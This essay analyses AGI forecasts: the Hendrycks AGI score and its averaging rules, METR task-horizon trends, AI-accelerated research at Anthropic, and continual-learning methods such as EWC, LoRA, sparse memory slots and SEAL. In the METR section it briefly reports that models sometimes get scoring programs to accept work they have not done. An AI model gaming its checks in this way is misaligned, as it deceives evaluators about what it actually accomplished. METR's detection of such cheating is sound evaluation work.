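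They call continual learning the most uncertain gap. They think a long context window can't make up for frozen weights over weeks or months, so a new method is needed. They expect a standard breakthrough to be enough, because the leading companies are now working on the problem and because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said many ideas close to existing ones might solve it, such as updating a model's weights during a session. But an executive's optimism is weak evidence of how big a breakthrough is needed, and Sutton and Byrnes both think the missing method requires a different kind of learner.

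Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The other nine abilities can add up to at most 90, so such a model would need more than half marks for memory storage. Khoja's forecast therefore implies at least a 50% chance that a model will do so by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo gave the same odds by the same date for AI that learns on the job, which is much harder.

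Khoja and Hiscott present their forecast as an answer to Karpathy's ten-year estimate for agents that could work like employees. But "A Definition of AGI" says that its score doesn't directly predict automation, so a model could pass 95% in 2028 and still be years away from working like an employee.

### One gap among several

GPT-5 is 43 points short of AGI on this scale. Memory storage accounts for ten of them, speed for seven, and retrieval, vision and working memory for six each. Hearing and speech account for four, reasoning for three and general knowledge for one. A perfect score on memory storage alone would have raised GPT-5's total to 67%, while perfect scores on everything else would have raised it to 90%. So continual learning is the largest single gap, but more than three-quarters of the missing points come from other abilities.

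The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that pace it would reach 95% around September 2028, very close to Khoja's median. The match is only weak support for his forecast, because two models are too few to establish a trend and the gains were uneven. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve, and those three account for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacks.

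### A stricter average

Adding up points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and zero on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 0)/10 = 81%, which sounds close to AGI. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They write that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with using a simple average.

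Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter score. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten ability scores. When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down even more. Fourati calculates the average for every *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of the results. He starts from the 58% version of GPT-5's score.

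| Type of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's combined score | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would normally make its geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a tiny positive number, in effect a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. He describes this number as the smallest competence a test could detect, but no real test can detect a millionth of full marks. If he had used 1% of full marks instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39% and its combined score about 36%.

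Fourati also argues that his scores agree better with difficult benchmarks. GPT-5's best result on ARC-AGI-2 was about 18%, closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable. The benchmark results he lists for GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, range from 1% on one set of mathematics problems to 94% on another.

His approach is more useful for showing how much the importance of continual learning depends on the averaging rule. He considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage instead of 0% and is otherwise the same. The arithmetic mean rises only three points, from 58% to 61%. His combined score, calculated from his formula, rises from 24% to about 55%, which is more than it rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

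How much a missing memory matters in practice depends on the work, and neither number measures this. A model can check a proof even if it forgets the conversation afterwards. But forgetting would make it nearly useless for running an office for a year, so the strict average is more accurate for that job.

### Do human tests work on machines?

An employer can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can learn a list of names can probably also learn the office routine. A database can store a million names but can't learn a routine, so the same test result is much weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities. This is a serious problem for the memory test in particular.

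Hendrycks and colleagues reply in part that a high score on Raven's matrices shows only skill at that kind of abstract reasoning, not general intelligence. They test many narrow skills separately so that a system can't pass by using strength in one to make up for weakness in another. To catch memorised answers, they advise graders to reword questions or use similar new ones, and they usually treat a high benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient. These precautions make it harder to pass a test by accident, but they don't show that the ten abilities, which psychologists found by studying people, are the right way to divide up what a machine can do.

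The definition itself sometimes departs from human testing. It gives three points for generating images and videos, which people can do only with tools or in their imagination. The authors admit that this isn't directly equivalent to a human ability, but defend it as a way to measure whether a system can turn abstract ideas into pictures.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, credits this one for relying on a theory that its authors can't rewrite whenever a model does well. It also notes how much they still had to decide, including how to adapt the tests, what conditions to set for memory, how to weight the abilities and how to combine the scores.

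### Are the weights arbitrary?

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their weights are "one of many possible configurations". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but uses five areas and gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability, which covers perceiving and moving. A model that had no body but was perfect in the other four areas would score 50% on that scale. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills.

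Moderate changes to the weights of the ten abilities, though, don't alter GPT-5's score very much. If memory storage counted for 20 points and the other nine shared the remaining 80 equally, the score would fall from 57% to 51%. Leaving memory storage out would raise it to 63%. The averaging rule makes a much bigger difference, so people who want to dispute the 57% would do better to challenge that rule than the weights.

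### No measure of how fast a system learns

The ten abilities don't include sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves from each example. Yet Patel and Sutskever both consider it one of the main differences between models and people. The paper's stated limitations don't include this omission.

Some of the tests do measure it indirectly. The system hears the phone number once, so a learner that needs 500 repetitions would fail. One point is for adaptation, which the authors test with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The person taking it has to work out a rule for sorting cards by being told only "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without warning. A system gets the point if it makes fewer than 15 errors, and GPT-5 didn't get it. The authors relate this test to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that later became central to the argument about GPT-6 Astra.

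But remembering a fact after hearing it once is different from learning a skill quickly, and the card test lasts only minutes. A system could score 100% and still need thousands of attempts to learn what a new employee picks up in a week. Giving more weight to memory storage wouldn't fix this, because the test doesn't measure how much practice the system needed to get better at anything.

### No official score since GPT-5

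In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no later model seems to have a published score on this scale. Fourati reports 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, but this isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 24%, because he calculated the Gemini score from 17 unrelated benchmarks. None of them tests long-term memory, and he warns that a total which leaves out an essential ability can't measure progress towards AGI.

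The definition was meant to stop people from arguing about AGI while meaning different things by it, and it can't do that if nobody applies it to new models. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus objected that Huang had offered no definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes Marcus for then using ten requirements of his own instead of the definition he had helped write.

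## Task-length trends and the case for AGI within a few years

METR kept testing new models after GPT-5, and many of the shortest AGI forecasts start from its results. Those results suggest that the length of task a model can complete doubles every few months. If that continues, models will soon complete tasks that take a skilled person a month. It's less clear whether such a model would be AGI, or whether any model could complete those tasks without the ability to keep learning.

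### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how task length is measured. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeeded in one, two and four hours, the task would count as a two-hour task.

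METR then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to 20. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

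The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, though it is often taken to be the length of time an AI can work on its own. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would. METR (2026) corrects this misreading in a note, where one of the method's main authors also complains that readers overstate the numbers' precision.

A model can do some tasks reliably even at its 50% horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This weakens the common objection that nobody would employ a worker who fails half the time, since a company could rely on GPT-5 for some two-hour tasks if it knew which ones. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one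 would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could decide the result.

It does report an 80% horizon, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If *b* were 0.86, for example, it would be a fifth as long. The two have grown at very similar rates, so the choice between them affects when a model reaches a given task length more than it affects the trend.

Cheating is harder to deal with. A model sometimes gets the scoring program to accept work it hasn't done, so METR searches the runs for cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones and correct the scores. The right score is still debatable, because counting a cheat as a failure may understate a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for cheating rather than for doing the task.

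### From GPT-5 to the top of the scale

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model hadn't changed. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. These are the main steps in the series since GPT-5:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
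| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The confidence intervals for GPT-5 (117 to 480 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (170 to 729 minutes) overlap so much that these measurements alone can't establish that Opus 4.5 was better.

The first two values in the table also predate a correction. METR's curve-fitting uses regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when there is little data. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in this step lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. GPT-5's 214 minutes could therefore have dropped to about 170.

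In METR's January figures, the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. On the old tasks, the doubling times for the two shorter periods were 165 and 109 days, so part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the test.

The 89-day figure is the best guide if reasoning models and the growth of reinforcement learning permanently changed the pace, but it comes from less than two years of data. The longer averages depend less on any one advance, but they include a period when companies built models quite differently. Mythos allows a rough check. The increase from GPT-5's 214 minutes to Mythos's 16 hours is about 2.2 doublings in the eight months between their releases, or about one every 112 days. Because 16 hours is a minimum, the true pace may have been faster.

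METR can't say how much faster, because it regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. According to its progress report, METR already considered the enlarged set nearly saturated by February (METR, 2026). Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time lies beyond them, and the estimate of that length depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve.

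### Extrapolating to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. Reaching that from GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes takes log₂(10,020/214), or about 5.5, doublings. Multiplying that by a doubling time gives the wait from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025. The last column adds 2.3 doublings, on the assumption that a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon.

| Doubling time | Wait for a one-month horizon at 50% | Date at 50% | Date at 80% |
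|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | about 490 days | December 2026 | July 2027 |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | about 730 days | August 2027 | June 2028 |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | about 1,090 days | July 2028 | October 2029 |

The starting point matters much less than the doubling time. Cutting GPT-5's horizon by 20% delays the 50% dates by one to two months. Starting instead from a 16-hour horizon in April 2026 gives dates of February 2027, June 2027 and January 2028. Even on the slowest of these trends, models reach month-long tasks within three years of GPT-5, which is why the measurements persuade people that AGI could be close.

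All of this depends on the doubling time staying the same. METR has found no sign of growth slowing, but an S-shaped trend looks exponential until it starts to bend, so its early part gives very little indication of when it will level off. Longer tasks may also be harder to train on, as Newman argued, because each attempt takes so long.

The extrapolation also applies only to tasks like METR's. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If models could handle only tasks a hundred times shorter in some profession than in programming, that profession would be 6.6 doublings behind, or about a year and a half at the fastest rate and three and a half years at the slowest.

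### Does a month-long task require learning?

Some month-long jobs are only collections of short ones. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand copies of a model could solve them in parallel. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have tried.

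METR's longer tasks therefore test whether a model can build on what it has just found out. The horizon more than quadrupled between GPT-5 and Mythos, even though both models had frozen weights. Larger context windows, better notes and better judgement about what to try next evidently produced large gains without continual learning. This counts against any claim that models stop making progress after the first hour of work.

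But the people whose times METR records start with no more background on the project than a new employee would have, and so does the model. Suppose an experienced employee works five times faster than a newcomer because she knows the code and the people who use it. A task that takes the newcomer 167 hours, or one working month, would take her about 33, which is less than a working week. A model with a one-month horizon would succeed at such a task only half the time. If it retained nothing from the project, it would start the next task with no more background than a newcomer, while she would be faster still.

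An ordinary month at work also includes much that METR leaves out of its tasks so that a program can score them. Requirements change, colleagues disagree, and it may take weeks to find out that a decision was bad. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. A frozen model might cope with a month of this by keeping excellent notes, but its ability to keep track of a 16-hour programming task is only modest evidence that it would.

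### Turning a trend into an AGI date

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, starts from the same measurements. It extrapolates the time horizon, estimates how long a horizon AI would need to do all the programming at an AI company, and then works out how much faster AI research would go. The second step involves a lot of judgement because it has to account for much of the difference between tidy tests and real work.

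The group also allows for doublings that get faster. Someone who can manage a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month project, whereas going from one minute to two can take a lot of new knowledge. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the wait for a one-month horizon falls from about 730 days to 580. The horizon then becomes infinite after 1,310 days, because the waiting times add up to a finite total. An infinite horizon may fairly describe an AI that can do any task a person can, however long, but the date depends on how much faster each doubling gets, which nobody can measure well.

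Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, a year later than the title suggests. By that November he said "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave later dates, in the early to middle 2030s. In January 2026 newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved his AGI forecast to 2034, but that date was for superintelligence, and his AGI forecast was still around 2030. Both men shortened their forecasts in April 2026, and by late November Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Within 20 months his AGI forecast had moved about two years later and then at least three years earlier, as forecasts that rely so much on a recent trend tend to do when the trend changes.

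Metaculus forecasters have generally given dates in the early 2030s for AGI. The question they are forecasting requires one system that can pass a long, adversarial Turing test, answer exam questions, solve programming problems and assemble a model car from instructions. A model with a one-month horizon in software might still not qualify because it can't assemble the car.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is far more cautious, with a median expert date of 2050 even assuming AGI arrives this century. This is partly because its definition covers every desk occupation, so the date depends on the one where AI is weakest. But if METR's trends hold, the definition can't explain a gap of two decades. If the weakest occupation had a time horizon a thousand times shorter than programming, it would be ten doublings behind, which is a little over five years even at the slowest rate. To reach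 2050, the panel must expect the trends to slow sharply, or expect some work to depend on abilities that don't improve with the time horizon, which could include learning on the job.

### Could automated research find the missing method?

People who expect AGI soon can accept that continual learning is necessary and still argue, as Kokotajlo did in answer to Patel, that automated research will make it possible sooner than people would on their own.

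How much sooner depends on the size of the speed-up. In mid-2025 Patel guessed that learning on the job was seven years away. If he was right about the amount of research required, but research has gone twice as fast since October 2025, the 6.7 years of work then remaining would take about 3.3 years. AI would learn on the job by early 2029 instead of mid-2032. If research goes 1.4 times as fast, the date is mid-2030, and if it goes three times as fast, it is around the end of 2027. If the speed-up keeps growing, these dates would be earlier still.

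This calculation assumes that the whole field speeds up, and that whatever makes AI better at benchmarks also helps people find new methods. The best evidence on the first assumption comes from one company, and there is very little evidence on the second.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

When Patel shortened his forecast, he cited METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and AI use between August and October 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees.

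The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

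The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Epoch's index of released models has risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024, as the scores of GPT-5 and its successors show. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration becomes clear only when you include Anthropic's unreleased models. That explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't test those models.

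They also have to take the rest largely on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but defended the decision, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR took no payment for the assessment and disclosed how much was missing, which makes its conclusion more credible than a company's claim about itself, but nobody else can reproduce it.

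### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Progress can accelerate for reasons other than automated research. In May 2026, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might be the start of an acceleration, but that it was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute could explain it. METR later examined Anthropic's figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

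METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and guesses the share is about 80%. If overall progress is twice as fast, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. METR considers the share very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Employees report much larger effects. Those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These answers came from interviews and informal Slack polls. The employees could be sincere even if AI has only doubled the pace of progress. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and didn't speed up the other 45%, research as a whole would go about twice as fast. For example, writing code faster wouldn't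 shorten an experiment that needs three weeks of computing time.

The volume of code is even less informative. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the September contributions. A few months earlier, when the increase was eightfold, Anthropic called it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The Decoder reports that 130 employees surveyed in March gave a median estimate of four times as much output, and that Anthropic thought the real number was somewhat lower.

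Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to work out what an eightfold increase in code means for research. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding, and each new piece of code is useful only alongside a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, she would have time for only twice as much other work, so her output of useful code could only double. An eightfold increase suggests either that the other work was less of a bottleneck than in this example or that much of the extra code is worth less. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with some of his assumptions, and nobody can tell from the code figures which explanation is right.

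Surveys outside Anthropic give smaller numbers. METR (2026) asked workers how much AI increased the value of their work. They estimated 1.3 times for March 2025, looking back, and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew that people had overestimated AI's effect in earlier studies. The best test would be to have the same researchers work with and without AI. According to The Decoder, METR thinks such an experiment would be extremely informative but hard to organise. METR has also introduced an "expenditure horizon", which compares the cost of agents with that of people but doesn't measure how much AI speeds people up.

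### Who leads the research?

For the argument about continual learning, what AI contributes to research matters as much as how fast the research goes. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In McCandlish's summary, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A method that lets models keep learning would presumably be one of those contributions.

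Anthropic's R&D index is meant to measure how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

The increase is striking, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the extrapolation covers a longer period than the data. A model can also lead a task without choosing the question. If Claude leads the easiest quarter of the work first, the next quarter will be harder, and the work that depends on original ideas may come last.

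METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind several times during the investigation and wasn't confident. This is moderately good evidence that Anthropic can keep improving the kind of model it already has. It is much weaker evidence that those models can invent a different way of learning, which Sutton and Byrnes think AGI needs. Automated research could still be very useful even if it doesn't quickly find such a method, for instance by testing thousands of variations on nightly fine-tuning. That may be enough to start with if Kokotajlo is right that a crude version of continual learning would come first.

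### The threshold in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public in late 2026, so it had to tell investors how close it was to that threshold.

In its first prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic discussed recursive self-improvement as a risk. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate them, and that one model could pass on its flaws to the next. In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said that it had decided the threshold was met.

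*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes both amendments. According to the second, Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, Anthropic had published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, in which it said that this model probably didn't meet the threshold. These statements are consistent because one is about a model and the other is about where the company expects its research to go. But headlines saying that Anthropic had crossed the threshold can easily give the impression that it had measured a doubling due to AI.

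METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already reached the threshold in July, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. AI's estimated contribution is about 1.8 times, with a wide margin of error, so it would be hard to say exactly when the effect reached two.

The filing could be read as advertising, since investors may like the idea of a product that improves itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks using AI to build better AI is the company's core business plan. But the company also had reason to be careful, because misleading investors in a prospectus can be very costly. The METR assessment is better evidence than the filing because METR isn't selling shares and looked at the data.

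Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that models couldn't yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to in the near future. He announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the same post, he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, so a 14-day wait would slow that cycle somewhat, while a 60- to 90-day wait would be longer than the typical gap between models. The company also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Trends in task length can't predict decisions like these. If other companies make similar decisions, AGI could arrive later than the extrapolations suggest, even if every technical assumption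 behind those extrapolations is right.

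## Methods that let a model learn after release

People have already proposed many ways for models to keep learning, and automated research might one day find another. Most proposals change the model's weights and are designed to limit the damage to its existing abilities. Others keep the weights frozen and improve the notes or instructions the model works from.

| Method | What changes | When | What it learns from |
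|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on important weights | All weights, but the important ones least | In a training run | New data |
| Replay | All weights | In a training run | New data mixed with old |
| LoRA | Small added modules | In a training run | New data |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | A small share of a million memory slots | After each small batch of text | New facts or documents |
| SEAL | Small added modules | After reading a passage | Training text that the model writes |
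| Titans | A small memory module | While the model is in use | Surprising input |
| Self-distillation | All weights | In a training run | The model's own behaviour when it can see an example |
| Continual backpropagation | All weights, with little-used units reset | At every training step | New data |
| GEPA and ACE | The prompt or a file of notes | Between tasks | The results of earlier attempts |

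### Why training on new material causes forgetting

Training lowers a model's error on the current data by moving every weight a small step:

θ ← θ − η∇L_new(θ)

L_new is the error on the new data. Its gradient, ∇L_new, shows how much the error would change if a given weight increased slightly, and η sets the size of the step. The formula doesn't use the old data, so the step also changes weights that old abilities depend on.

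The first few steps usually do little harm because earlier training has already brought the old error close to a minimum, where small changes to the weights barely affect it. After that, the damage grows roughly with the square of the distance each weight moves, and it's much greater for some weights than for others.

A hypothetical network has two weights, *a* and *b*. Its error on an old task is 10(a − 1)² + 0.1(b − 1)², so moving *a* away from 1 raises that error a hundred times as much as moving *b* the same distance. Its error on a new task is (a + b − 4)². Both weights start at 1, where the old error is 0 and the new error is 4. Ordinary training on the new task moves both weights equally until they reach 2, which solves the new task but raises the old error to 10.1. Keeping *a* at 1 and moving *b* to 3 would also have solved the new task, with an old error of only 0.4.

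Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, steer training towards solutions like this by adding a penalty for moving important weights:

L = L_new + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Fᵢ is the importance of weight *i* to the old task, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. (The paper uses λ/2, which only changes the scale of λ.) To estimate Fᵢ, the training program measures how much the network's answers on the old task change with that weight, squares the result, and averages the squares over many examples.

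In the two-weight network, with λ at 1 and importances of 10 for a and 0.1 for b, training ends near a = 1.02 and b = 2.80. The error is 0.03 on the new task and 0.33 on the old one. An equal penalty of 5.05 on each weight would leave both weights at about 1.28, with errors of 2.05 on the new task and 0.81 on the old one, both higher.

Kirkpatrick and his co-authors, who included Demis Hassabis, found the same pattern in a real network. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits, then shuffled the pixels in a fixed way to make each new task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight preserved them better but left the network unable to learn new ones well. With the weighted penalty, it could remember the old tasks and learn the new ones.

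They also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 to 1, where 1 meant human level or better. With ordinary training, the total for all ten games stayed below 1. With the penalty, the network learned to play several games, but it also had a few weights reserved for each game and a short-term store of recent play, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the result.

The penalty is harder to apply to a large language model because the training program has to store each weight's old value and importance, which adds two trillion numbers for a model with a trillion weights. According to *Continual Learning* (2020), a full record of importance would need a number for every pair of weights, so in practice researchers use an approximation that keeps one number per weight and ignores how weights interact.

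The developer also needs examples of the abilities to protect. A language model's abilities cover almost everything people write about, and any that are missing from the sample may get little protection. Each new task makes more weights hard to change, which leaves less room for learning. The penalty for changing weights also protects outdated facts as firmly as correct ones.

### Rehearsing old data and adding new weights

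Replay mixes old training data with the new, so that each training step also takes account of the error on the old data. This can work well. Hou and colleagues describe an experiment in which models with 405 million and 10 billion weights trained on new collections of text along with a small share of the original text. With a suitable schedule for the size of the training steps, their performance on the original kind of text hardly declined.

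Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) that replay gets less practical as a model gains experience, because there is more old data to replay. A modern model also goes through several kinds of training, so the developer has to preserve both what it knows and how it follows instructions. A company that has only downloaded the finished weights may not have the original data.

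LoRA freezes the original weights, trains a small added module, and needs no old data. It replaces *W*, one of the model's tables of weights, with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are long, thin tables, and trains only *B* and *A*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. If *B* and *A* are each 16 wide, together they have 131,072, less than 1% as many.

Removing the LoRA module restores the original model exactly, so in one sense LoRA forgets nothing. But while the module is on, it can affect every answer, including those unrelated to the new material. Other research that Lin and colleagues cite found that LoRA forgets less than ordinary fine-tuning but also learns less.

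### Changing a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues tried to store each new fact separately from the weights that other abilities use. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots. The model looks up only a few of these slots for each token, so most of the memory is not used for any given answer.

Training only the slots that a new fact uses isn't enough, because some of them also help with grammar or general knowledge. The method therefore ranks the slots with a formula from document search:

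score(i) = (uses of slot i in this batch / all uses in this batch) × log[(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

*N* is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (1,000 in this experiment), and nᵢ is how many of those batches use slot *i*. A slot that accounts for 3% of the current uses but appears in all 1,000 ordinary batches scores zero, because log(1) is zero. A slot that accounts for 0.3% but appears in four ordinary batches scores about 0.016. The training program updates the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

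The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. Each fact came as a batch of 64 paraphrases, and each batch updated 500 memory slots. The researchers measured forgetting with NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. The model's score fell by 89% after fine-tuning all the weights, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with the memory slots. Updating the memory slots also taught the model at least as much of the new material as the other two methods did.

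This is strong evidence that updating only a few weights can greatly reduce forgetting when a model learns isolated facts. It's much weaker evidence about skills, such as judging which chart will persuade a manager's board, because a skill like that probably doesn't fit in 500 slots. The original model also had its memory layer from pretraining onward, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to existing models and again found little forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning badly damaged their mathematical reasoning.

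### A model that writes its own training data

A correction is often too short to train on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system developed at MIT that addresses this by having the model expand the text. The model reads a passage and writes several implications of it. If the passage gave the sales manager's rule that the financial year begins in April, one implication would be that the third quarter runs from October to December. The system then trains a LoRA module on these sentences.

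A second, slower process teaches the model to write useful sentences for its own training. The model writes several sets for each passage, and a separate copy of it is trained on each set. The copies are tested on questions about the passage without seeing it. Another round of training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of sentences that produced the best results.

The model answered 33.5% of questions about passages it could no longer see correctly after training on the passages alone, and 47.0% with SEAL. The training sentences SEAL generated also worked better than ones from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. In a separate test on visual puzzles, SEAL had a success rate of 72.5%, compared with 20% without the practice stage. But that test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because a model of this size could solve them with the right training settings.

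*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that in SEAL, the model controls only the training text and some settings, while a fixed rule updates the model. The practice stage rewards only answers about the new material, so it doesn't reward the model for choosing training text that protects its old abilities.

### Learning at different speeds

Transformer compares this problem with human memory. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and fairly separately, while the neocortex changes slowly. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, has a similar division. Its main network stays frozen, and a small memory module changes its own weights when the input is surprising. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends the idea to a network whose parts update at several speeds.

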